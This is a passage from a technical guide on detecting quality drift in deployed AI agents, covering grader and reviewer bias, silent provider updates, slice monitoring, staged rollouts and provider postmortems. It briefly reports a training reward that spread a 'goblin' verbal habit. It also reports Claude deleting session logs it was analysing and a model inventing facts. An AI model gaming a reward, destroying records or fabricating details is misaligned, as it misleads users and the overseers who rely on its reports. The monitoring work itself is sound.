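Liu gives an example of a grader that seemed to change while its version name stayed the same. In May 2026, an agent that learned from GPT-4o's verdicts on one kind of task carried its new habits over to another kind in all eight repetitions. In June, with the same dated version of GPT-4o, this effect was exactly zero in all eight. Liu attributes the change to an unannounced update. But the calls went through a reseller, and the effect came back in late June when Liu used a different service. A broken connection or a fault in reading the replies could also have produced the zeros. The case is a good reason to recheck a grader, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI changed the model.

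### Two reviewers and an interviewing agent

Human graders differ too, and Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, measured how much this mattered for a deployed agent. The agent conducts roughly 32,000 to 91,000 live job interviews a week, by voice and video, for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. They scored each recording on nine areas, such as latency, audio quality and conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into one index, expressed in standard deviations.

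Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch, and a third reviewer scored part of a single batch. B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's in the same batches. The fortnight a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%.

To separate the reviewers from the agent, Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

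score = state of the agent in that batch + strictness of the reviewer + noise.

The two reviewers overlapped in nine batches, and a gap between their scores within a batch can't come from a change in the agent between batches. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, which lowered the raw average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted index rose by 0.48, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

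Over the whole period, the raw trend was flat, at 0.002 standard deviations a month, so a manager reading the raw averages would have seen no progress. After adjustment and smoothing, the index rose by 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. The best check on the adjustment is to leave out Reviewer B. Reviewer A's scores alone rose by 0.124 a month, slightly more than the adjusted trend of 0.102.

Adjusting all of B's scores by the same amount would not have been enough to correct for B's strictness. B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations lower than A did, but the two nearly agreed about frozen video, where there is less to interpret. B was more lenient than A about *critical failures*, a short list of deal-breakers such as a dropped session, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often in the same batches. A company therefore has to measure the gap between its graders separately for each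 type of defect.

The rate of critical failures also moved differently from the index. It rose from 2.8% of interviews in March to a peak of 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5% in August. Around a release on 12 April, the index improved by 0.20 standard deviations while critical failures rose by 4.7 points. Some of these failures may have been recording faults caused by a bug whose start date is unknown. When a candidate reconnected, the system could start a second recording that overwrote the first, and a reviewer might have scored the result as a failure of the agent.

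The form's nine areas also didn't cover everything that could go wrong. In a test version of the agent that the company never released, the reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the scores in the nine areas barely moved. A general question at the end of a detailed form takes little effort to add and can catch problems that the specific questions miss.

### Changes that nobody logged

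AWS recommends checking whether unusual behaviour coincides with configuration changes and model updates. At micro1, this would have missed the largest jump in the index, a rise of 0.34 standard deviations around 1 June, because the last production release had been seven weeks earlier.

Zhang and Esposito offer three possible explanations. Someone may have changed a setting stored outside the code repository, the model's provider may have updated what it served under the same name, or the interviews may have changed. The interviews did change. Software jobs grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and the share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's. The recordings carried no label for the job or the candidate, so the researchers couldn't standardise the scores to a fixed mix of jobs and candidates. Storing the type of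 task with every graded run would have made that possible.

Support tickets are a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers. From May to September, the number of tickets about interviews grew more slowly than both the number of interviews and the number of tickets about technical issues, which candidates file through the same system. Interview tickets fell by about 7% a month relative to interviews and by about 10% a month relative to technical tickets. This supports the view that the agent improved over the summer, but the ticket record starts only in May, and candidates may have become less inclined to complain.

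Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they can't say whether the evaluations caused the improvement, because every part of the product was evaluated and no entry in the change log mentions an evaluation result. The scores would also look the same if both reviewers had gradually become more lenient together. The case is strong that the scores improved after adjusting for the reviewers, but weaker that the improvement came entirely from the agent, because the applicants changed so much.

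### How long an evaluation stays useful

If an agent can change without anyone logging it, last month's evaluation gradually becomes less informative. Zhang and Esposito model this by letting the agent's state move by a random amount each week, with variance q. If P is the variance of the estimate just after an evaluation, the variance s weeks later is P + qs. The evaluation has lost its use once this uncertainty is as large as D, the size of a change the company cares about. Setting P + qs equal to D² gives

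s = (D² − P) / q.

The estimated unlogged movement in one week is 0.086 standard deviations, so q is 0.086², or 0.0074. D is set to 0.20, the change around the April release, which was the largest observed around any release. P is about 0.003. The useful life is then (D² − P)/q = (0.04 − 0.003)/0.0074, or about five weeks.

That figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of one to 21 weeks. Without the jump around 1 June, the estimate of q falls to zero. The index seems to have stayed flat for long periods and then moved suddenly, so an evaluation might stay accurate for three months or be out of date the next day. Five weeks is a rough average for one agent over five months, and another company would have to estimate its own q.

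The same model gives a formula for how often to evaluate. Suppose a batch of evaluations costs c, and each unit of variance in the company's estimate costs it κ a week through worse decisions. Evaluating every h weeks then costs, on average,

c/h + κ(P + qh/2)

a week. The first term is the cost of the evaluations. The second contains qh/2 because the added variance grows from zero to qh between evaluations and averages half of that. A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. If the batches are large enough for P to stay roughly constant, the total is lowest at

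h = √(2c / κq).

An agent should be evaluated twice as often if its q is four times as large, and half as often if each batch costs four times as much.

The researchers don't calculate the best interval for micro1, because they don't know κ. But the formula can also show what κ would have to be for a given interval to be best. The company paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. At that rate, a fortnightly batch is best if κ is about $243,000, meaning that an uncertainty of 0.2 standard deviations costs the company about $9,700 a week. A manager may find it easier to judge whether that cost is plausible than to choose an interval directly.

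In this model, an evaluation has no value if the company would make the same repairs whatever the result. At micro1, results arrived every two weeks, but the production agent changed only three times in five months. The formula is also meant for changes that nobody logs. The company knows the date of each release, so it can schedule an evaluation right after each one.

### Changes by the model's provider

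Companies that use another firm's model often suspect the provider when quality drops. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title to mean changes that materially affect users but are not publicly disclosed, and compares what nine model providers publish.

An *alias* is a model name that points to whichever version the provider currently recommends. The alias "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases in turn over nineteen months. A company that uses an alias can get a new model without changing its own code, even if the provider announces the change. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends calling a fixed version instead and recording its name with every run.

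Users who rely on a fixed model name have to trust the provider not to change the model behind it. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied offer versioned names, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. Such verification is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a fingerprint computed from its content. Eight of the nine providers publish a changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) document changes in behaviour version by version. These findings show that a provider could change a model unnoticed, but not how often this happens.

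Someone has to keep testing a model to find out whether it has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (the addresses where providers serve their models). They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the most likely first tokens of its reply, and looked for day-to-day shifts far outside the usual variation. Over 43 years of tracking, summed across endpoints, they found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year.

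Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, most of them served by companies that hadn't developed them. The researchers found no changes in 6.9 combined years of tracking OpenAI's endpoints. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The ten providers did not include Anthropic or Google, so the study provides little evidence about many of the models that run today's agents.

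A later method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the response, so a tiny change in the model can change which one it outputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 inexpensive endpoints in 23 days. At least one of the changes was public, because the host, Together AI, had announced in its changelog that it was redirecting requests to a different model.

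Both methods detect changes, whether or not they are harmful. A single step of further training can trigger them, and new server software may too. Where the provider reveals token probabilities, the first method costs only about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, so a company could run it continuously. When it detects a change, the company could check whether its standardised defect rate moved on the same day.

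There is less evidence of a model's behaviour changing while its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one measured bias had halved between June and August, while a related one hadn't changed. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of repetitions. In August, at the highest effort setting, it reasoned every time but wrote only about 80% as much. This looks like a change in how the provider ran the model, although the study couldn't identify the cause. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests an unannounced infrastructure change, but ordinary randomness between runs explains the result just as well.

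A model can get worse for weeks while its name stays the same. The best-documented cases are those a provider has admitted, such as the faults described in Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025. But the provider isn't necessarily the most likely cause when a company's defect rate rises. A company that suspects its provider should first regrade some archived runs, because its grader may depend on the same provider.

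## When only part of the traffic gets worse

A fault that affects only one *slice* of an agent's traffic can do a lot of harm there and barely change the fleet's overall failure rate. A slice is a part of the traffic that shares a feature, such as a user setting, a task type or a server pool. OpenAI's incident notice *Increased latency for Codex compaction for a subset of users* (2026) includes the caveat that the company's availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's availability may differ.

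### A bad slice in a healthy fleet

Suppose 2% of the invented fleet's runs use a particular setting, and a release raises their defect rate from 0.5% to 5%. These 400 runs a day used to produce 2 defects and now produce 20. The fleet's daily total rises from 100 to 118, an increase of less than two standard deviations. The control chart described earlier, with its limit of 130, would take about a week on average to raise an alarm.

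Reading the defects may not help either. A reviewer who picks ten of the 118 at random will find two or fewer from the slice about three times in four. Unless each run's record includes the setting, these will look like unrelated single failures.

The slice's own count leaves no doubt, because chance would turn an expected 2 defects into 20 less than once in a trillion days. In general, if a slice has a share s of the n runs and its defect rate rises by δ from p, the rise in standard deviations is

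for the whole fleet: sδ√n / √(p(1 − p)),

for the slice alone: δ√(sn) / √(p(1 − p)).

Measured in standard deviations, the rise within the slice is 1/√s times as large as the rise across all runs, where s is the slice's share of the runs. For a 2% slice, that is a factor of about 7, so 1.8 standard deviations becomes 12.8. The company doesn't have to isolate the slice exactly. If it examines a group with 10% of the runs that includes all the affected ones, the rise is still 5.7 standard deviations. Splitting the runs by an unrelated feature makes detection harder, because each part has the same diluted rise and fewer runs.

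*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes the automatic checks Meta runs when it updates its services and calls accurate targeting "the single largest lever for detection latency". *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that tests of average performance miss declines in subgroups. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists slice-level detection among the established techniques.

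### Two hundred slices

A company rarely knows in advance which slice will go wrong, so it has to watch many. Suppose it sorts the fleet's runs in four ways, by user setting, task type, software version and server pool, with 50 equal slices in each. That gives 200 slices of 400 runs, and each run belongs to four of them. A healthy slice averages 2 defects a day and reaches 6 on only 1.6% of days, but across 200 slices an alarm set at 6 defects would still go off falsely about three times a day.

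The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 200 slices, keeping the chance of any false alarm on a given day below 5% means allowing each slice a 0.025% chance (5%/200), which raises the threshold to 9 defects.

| Threshold for each slice | False alarms across 200 slices | Chance of detecting a rise to 1% that day | Chance of detecting a rise to 5% that day |
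|---|---|---|---|
| 6 defects | 3 a day | 21% | over 99.9% |
| 9 defects | one every three weeks | 2% | 99.8% |
| 11 defects | one every 20 months | 0.3% | 99% |

The correction barely reduces the chance of detecting a tenfold rise in a slice's defect rate, but it means the daily check will usually miss a doubling. Pooling two weeks of runs, with the same correction, raises the chance of detecting the doubling to above 80%.

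The *Holm–Bonferroni* method is slightly less strict. It ranks the slices by p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed. The smallest p-value has to be below 5%/200, the next below 5%/199, and so on until one fails. The guarantee is the same, and it also holds for overlapping slices. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance between subgroups, uses this method and warns against testing every pair of subgroups against each other, which for 200 slices would mean 19,900 tests. Combining features also requires many tests, because the four ways of sorting give 15,000 combinations of two features, such as one setting on one server pool. Each combination has only about eight runs a day.

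Choosing a slice after looking at the results is a less obvious form of multiple testing. An engineer who scans the 200 counts and finds a slice with 7 defects may calculate that a healthy slice has at least that many on fewer than one day in 200. But if all 200 slices are healthy, at least one will have 7 or more defects on nearly 60% of days. The engineer can check whether the slice has really got worse by counting its defects again the next day, because those runs were not used to choose it.

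Checks should report how large a change is as well as whether it is significant. Meta is extending its checks to report how far and how widely a metric passed its threshold, so that its deployment system can respond less drastically when the metric barely passes the threshold in a small slice of traffic than when it exceeds it tenfold across a region.

### Three server faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults made Anthropic's Claude models worse for some requests. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware and sells it directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so each fault reached a different part of the traffic.

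| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | from 4 September |
| Stray characters in replies | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 to 12 September |

The routing fault sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that accepts inputs of a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic balanced load between servers misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud the share never passed 0.18%.

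Anthropic doesn't report how much worse the misrouted replies were. If the same fault hit the invented fleet and gave misrouted runs a defect rate of 7%, misrouting 0.8% of runs would raise the daily total of defective runs from 100 to about 110, which is within ordinary variation. Misrouting 16% would raise it to about 308. The defect rate among misrouted runs would be the same in both cases, but only the larger share would raise the total noticeably.

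The routing was also "sticky", so once a message went to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. Suppose 1,000 users each send 50 messages in five sessions of ten, and 0.8% of messages go to the wrong servers. If each message is routed at random, about 330 users get at least one bad reply and hardly anyone gets more than two. If each session stays on one server, only about 40 users are affected, but they typically get ten bad replies in a row. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. Counting failures per user would have revealed the users with many, whereas the total is the same whether ten failures affect one person or ten.

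The dropped-token fault was hard to reproduce. A shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed the workaround in a rewrite. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether a debugging tool was running. After one successful rerun, the original failure would have wrongly looked like an isolated event.

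Users noticed the decline in early August, before it showed up in Anthropic's own measurements. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the reports didn't point to a single cause.

The most useful statistic for the routing fault would have been the defect rate of short requests on each type of server. For the stray characters, Anthropic could have counted Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts, separately for each kind of hardware. They are normally so rare there that even a few would have stood out. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

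Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may record a success. The company also acknowledged relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. It promised more sensitive ones, continuous evaluation on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating user feedback. Evaluating on those systems would help with a routing fault, but if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, about four of 500 test tasks would go to the wrong servers. Sending the same 500 tasks to each type of server would be a much stronger test.

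### Features that nobody recorded

In October 2025, OpenAI checked whether Codex had got worse for only part of its traffic. The main product metrics had shown no evidence of a decline, so engineers trained models to predict user retention from features of the requests, including software version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, the retention data gave this some support, and OpenAI removed those machines. A search over so many features can turn up differences by chance, but this is less likely when two kinds of data agree.

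A search of this kind can't find a slice if the records lack the feature that defines it. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a fault that first shipped in Codex on 1 October 2025 and was still present when OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. The fault changed the environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) inside the commands Codex ran, so some tools silently fell back to other behaviour. Fitch, who reported the cause in January 2026, says it appeared only in release builds and with certain arrangements of the user's environment. OpenAI had evaluated every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first affected version, but its test machines may not have had an arrangement that triggered the fault.

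Two faults can also look like one. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes a database service behind ChatGPT where programs kept crashing in a way that seemed impossible. Engineers first studied a few crashes in detail, but they found a counterexample to every explanation. They then had ChatGPT write a script that classified every crash of the previous year from its memory record. One type of crash occurred in a single region and had a clear start date, and the engineers traced it to one faulty machine. The other was spread across many clusters and came from an 18-year-old bug in a software library. The counterexamples that had ruled out the library were all crashes on the faulty machine. This was ordinary software, not an agent, but Anthropic's overlapping faults caused the same confusion. A company that groups all its defects together can reject the right explanation for some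 of them because it doesn't fit the others.

### Three product changes in spring 2026

The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026 were in the product around the model, and customers who called the model directly were unaffected. Anthropic explains that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

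The lower default effort affected people who had not chosen an effort level. Anthropic had lowered the default because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It told users about the change and later made the setting more visible, but most kept the default.

The clearing bug affected only sessions that a user resumed after more than an hour. Normally, Claude's earlier reasoning stays in the conversation, so the model still has its reasons for each edit. In a resumed session, the bug discarded all but the latest block of reasoning on each request. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the bug discarded even the reasoning from the current turn. Users reported that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

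Resumed sessions may have more defects than others anyway, because people tend to leave long tasks and come back to them. The company can remove this difference by comparing changes:

effect of the bug = change in resumed sessions − change in uninterrupted sessions.

Suppose the defect rate rises from 0.9% to 2.4% in resumed sessions, and from 0.5% to 0.6% in the others because the week's work is harder. Subtracting the second rise from the first leaves about 1.4 percentage points due to the bug. If the baseline is the three weeks before 26 March, when the lower effort setting was already in place, the effect of that setting largely cancels out as well.

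Tracking cache misses in resumed sessions could have shown the bug sooner. Anthropic caches recent conversation text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. A resumed session should miss the cache once and then use it normally, but the bug caused misses on later requests too. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Cache misses would have risen on the first day, even in runs where the agent worked well without its earlier reasoning.

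The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

Users again reported the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's response. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had shifted from researching before editing to editing straight away. In InfoQ's view, the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, though the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim.

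The audit is better evidence that behaviour changed than of why it changed. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) is a version of it with the same counts. According to a note in that version, Claude wrote the analysis and had deleted most of the January logs, so the baseline was only a summary. The note also dates the start of the decline to February, before any of Anthropic's three changes. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that a February update had hidden the model's reasoning from the interface without reducing it, so stored transcripts would show less reasoning than had taken place. But Cherny also confirmed that since 9 February the model had set the length of its own reasoning, which could have shortened it.

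The line that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April applied much more widely. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic found the 3% drop in one of a broader set of evaluations, when it removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did.

Broader testing raises the multiple-testing problem again. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations at the 5% level, at least one will show a significant change by chance 64% of the time. Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluations or their margins of error, but it found the same drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation. Removing the line at once was sensible even if the drop was noise, since deleting a recent instruction does little harm.

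Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will get a waiting period and a gradual rollout, and more staff will use the exact public version. Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 found the clearing bug when it had that context, though Opus 4.6 did not. These measures would probably have caught the prompt line. It is less certain that they would have caught the clearing bug, because the list includes no evaluation that leaves a session idle for an hour and then resumes it.

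### Goblins

A change can also spread through a fleet without making any single answer defective. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, both in ChatGPT and in Codex. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, so a grader that read answers one at a time would have had no reason to flag it.

The first sign came in November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the model mention a few creatures asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. Staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

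OpenAI then compared the settings that users could choose. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of the traffic. This concentration counted against an internet trend as the explanation, because a trend would have spread more evenly across the settings.

Users who choose a nerdy personality might talk about fantasy more often, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that training caused the habit. Stronger evidence came from training data in which the model had answered the same task several times. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without those words.

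The slice helped OpenAI find the cause, but the habit had already spread beyond it. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. According to OpenAI, a rewarded habit appears in more of the model's answers, and some of those answers later become training examples. The company retired the personality in March and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

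A routine comparison of word frequencies between releases could have found the goblins without a researcher's hunch. If OpenAI had compared 50,000 words, the Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below one in a million for each word. For a word that appeared 100 times in the old sample, a rise of 175% would pass easily and a rise of 52% would only just pass, even with the old frequency treated as exact. Many harmless words would pass too, because new models write differently and users discuss different things, so people would have to check which of the flagged words are a problem.

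### Runs that engineers can't read

Once a company knows which part of its traffic has got worse, its engineers usually need to read some of the runs to find out why. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported as feedback. The controls protected users but also kept engineers from the examples they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

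Anthropic's *Data usage* explains what the company receives from Claude Code. If a user rates a session, Anthropic records only the rating. Claude Code may separately ask for the transcript, and uploads it only if the user selects "Yes". Users can also send a full conversation with a feedback command. Anthropic routinely measures speed, reliability and patterns of use. These measurements include no code or file paths, and are usually off by default for customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud.

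Shared transcripts are not a random sample. Suppose users of the invented fleet share 10% of defective runs and 1% of sound ones. About 4.8% of the shared runs would be defective, nearly ten times the true rate of 0.5%. If press reports about a decline led more people to share bad runs, that percentage would rise even if the agent stayed the same.

A few transcripts can still rule out a cause. In another exchange, Cherny (bcherny) read five transcripts that users had identified by feedback number. Telemetry showed that all five sessions had used high effort, so the lower default had not caused these failures. The model had invented facts, such as a version number, in turns where it had produced no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning off the feature that lets the model decide how long to think, but one of the users soon reported similar poor results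 without it. Because the five sessions were chosen for having gone badly, they can't show how common the problem was.

Some conversations no longer exist when an investigation begins. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days. The lower effort setting was in place for 34 days, so by its last day a 30-day limit would have deleted every conversation from before the change. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* describes a stricter arrangement for some enterprise customers, in which the company normally stores no prompts or responses after replying. The newest models, Fable 5 to 5.2, require retention by default, so some of these customers can't use them. Where contracts allow it, a company could have a model grade each run immediately and keep only the label and the run's technical features. That would show which slice had got worse, but not what went wrong in it.

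Another option is to summarise conversations in groups. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that uses models to extract the topic of each conversation, group similar ones and describe each group, so that staff can explore patterns without reading the originals. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from such summaries, notes that Clio discards groups with too few conversations (for example, fewer than 50) or too few users. If the company applied that limit to the invented fleet's defective runs, the slice with 20 defects a day would stay hidden until the third day, and the broken build file described earlier, with four a day, would stay hidden for almost two weeks. A lower limit would reveal small slices sooner but protect users' privacy less.

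## What a new release changed: staged rollouts and replay

When an agent's defect rate rises soon after a release, the release is a likely cause, but the users' work, the grader or a server may also have changed that week. To attribute the rise to the release, a company has to estimate what the rate would have been without it. It can base the estimate on the weeks before the release, on users who still have the old configuration, or on a *replay*, which runs both configurations on inputs recorded from real use.

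| Comparison | Main assumption | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Nothing else that affects the rate changed at the same time | Harder work, a new grader, a second release |
| Old and new side by side | Chance alone decides which runs get the new configuration | Volunteers with unusual work, too few users |
| Replay | Recorded inputs resemble future ones, and the tools respond as they would in service | Missing files, unrealistic tools, new habits among users |

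### Before and after

Comparing the week before a release with the week after uses all the traffic and needs no preparation. In the invented fleet, a rise from 700 to 840 weekly defects was 3.6 standard errors if runs fail independently. But that standard error covers only chance variation in the counts. Suppose the underlying rate also varies from week to week, for reasons unrelated to releases, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two weeks then increases from 0.028 to 0.063 points, and the same rise in defects is only 1.6 standard errors.

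The company needs more weeks of history to see how much the failure rate changes from week to week without a release. More runs in those two weeks wouldn't help, because these changes affect all of a week's runs together.

Overlapping releases make it harder to measure the effect of each change. Claude Code's lower effort setting and clearing bug, for example, were both live for 12 days. Comparing the whole fleet's defect rate on those days with the rate in February would have measured their combined effect. Withdrawing the changes one at a time gives a second comparison for each. If the defect rate rises when a change is released and falls when it is withdrawn, coincidence is much less likely.

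### Old and new side by side

In a *staged rollout*, a company gives the new configuration to a small share of traffic, then increases that share in steps. The old and new configurations receive work from the same days, and the same grader labels the results, so harder work or a stricter grader affects both groups. The comparison is fair only if the company assigns users to the new configuration at random. If users volunteer for it, they may bring harder projects, which would give the new group more defects even if the agent is no worse.

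Starting with a small share of traffic limits the harm a bad release can do, but it also gives the company less data. At 5% of traffic, 1,000 of the fleet's daily runs use the new configuration. Detecting a rise in the defect rate from 0.5% to 0.6% takes about 33,000 of these runs, or a month. This assumes a one-sided test, which looks only for increases, with an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With the same error rates, detecting a jump to 2% takes only about 240 runs, or six hours. The formula used for these estimates is rough when the expected number of defects is this small, and an exact calculation gives about 275 runs, with the alarm set at four defects.

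These figures treat the old rate as known. If the company measures it at the same time on the rest of the traffic, the 33,000 rises to about 35,000. The table shows how the waiting time falls as the rollout widens, and what a bad release would cost meanwhile:

| Share on the new configuration | Time to detect a rise to 0.6% | Time to detect a rise to 1% | Extra defects a day if the rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
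| 5% | 35 days | 1.7 days | 15 |
| 25% | 9 days | 11 hours | 75 |
| 50% | 7 days | 9 hours | 150 |

Widening the rollout from 25% to 50% saves only two days, because the group on the old configuration shrinks and its failure rate becomes less certain.

A 5% rollout provides almost no evidence about severe defects. If the new configuration had the fleet's 0.01% rate of severe defects, it would produce one every ten days on average. If none appeared in three days, the rule of three would still put the upper bound on its rate at about 0.1%, ten times the old rate.

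Dependence between runs can weaken the small rollout's ability to detect a change much further. If the company assigns whole users to the new configuration, 5% of its 1,000 users is 50 people. With the earlier correlation of 0.007 between runs by the same user, 35 days of their runs give as much information as about 5,900 independent runs. The effective sample size can't exceed 50/0.007, or about 7,100, however long the company waits, so it never reaches the 33,000 needed.

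Assigning each session at random avoids most of this, because the same people then appear in both groups and their differences largely cancel out. But users then switch versions between sessions, which is confusing if the versions behave differently and unworkable if the agent keeps memory across sessions. The company can instead keep each user on one version and adjust for the type of task, which is the only source of the correlation in this example.

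### Five small declines

Each release can look acceptable next to the one before it while the agent gets steadily worse. Suppose the company ships five releases, each 0.02 percentage points worse than the last, so that the defect rate climbs from 0.50% to 0.60%. It tests each one for a week against its predecessor, with half the traffic on each. Each test has only a 13% chance of detecting a 0.02-point rise. There is therefore about a 50% chance that all five releases pass, in which case the fleet ends up with 20 more defects a day.

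If the company also runs the fifth release alongside the original configuration for a week, the difference is 0.10 points, and the same test detects it 81% of the time. A fixed older baseline helps because the small declines add up while the test's margin of error stays roughly the same.

Keeping an old configuration in service can be difficult. The provider may retire its model, and a library update can break its tools, making the new release look better than it is. Stored results from the original configuration take less work to use, but using them means going back to a before-and-after comparison. Replaying a fixed set of recorded tasks is often the easiest compromise, provided the company can still run the old configuration and adds newer tasks from time to time.

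Under a stricter rule, a new release passes only if the data rule out a rise in the failure rate of more than, say, 0.05 points. A release that is exactly as good as the old one then needs about 246,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of passing, which takes 25 days if each gets half the traffic. The company also has to measure the 0.05 points from the fixed baseline, because otherwise five releases could each add 0.05 points, for a total rise of 0.25 points.

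### The same task under two versions

A replay can show which tasks a new release broke, as well as whether the overall rate moved. Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, uses such changes to decide which versions of an agent to accept. A task makes a *pass-to-fail* change if the current version passes it and the candidate fails it, and a *fail-to-pass* change if the reverse happens. The pass-to-fail rate is

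tasks that changed from pass to fail / tasks the current version passed.

AgentDevel improves an agent in rounds. It runs the current version on a fixed set of tasks, and a model that can't see the agent's prompt or code describes what went wrong in each failure. Scripts count the common symptoms, and the system writes one candidate version meant to fix them. The candidate runs on the same tasks, and a gate accepts it only if the failures it fixes are mostly the intended ones and it breaks few tasks that used to work.

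Zhang's gate uses no significance test, although an agent that hasn't changed at all will also pass some tasks once and fail them the next time. If 700 tasks each have a 95% chance of passing again, about 35 will fail on a rerun by chance. *McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, allows for this. It ignores tasks with the same result under both versions. If the versions are equally good, the remaining tasks should split about evenly between the two directions, like coin tosses. With b pass-to-fail and c fail-to-pass changes,

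z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The earlier comparison of an old and a new grader on the same runs used this calculation. For small counts, the exact version uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. The last column below applies it to five of the eleven candidates from AgentDevel's run on StableToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks:

| Candidate | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Gate | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
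|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | accepted | under one in a million |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | rejected | 12% |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | rejected | 31% |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | accepted | 45% |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | rejected | 100% |

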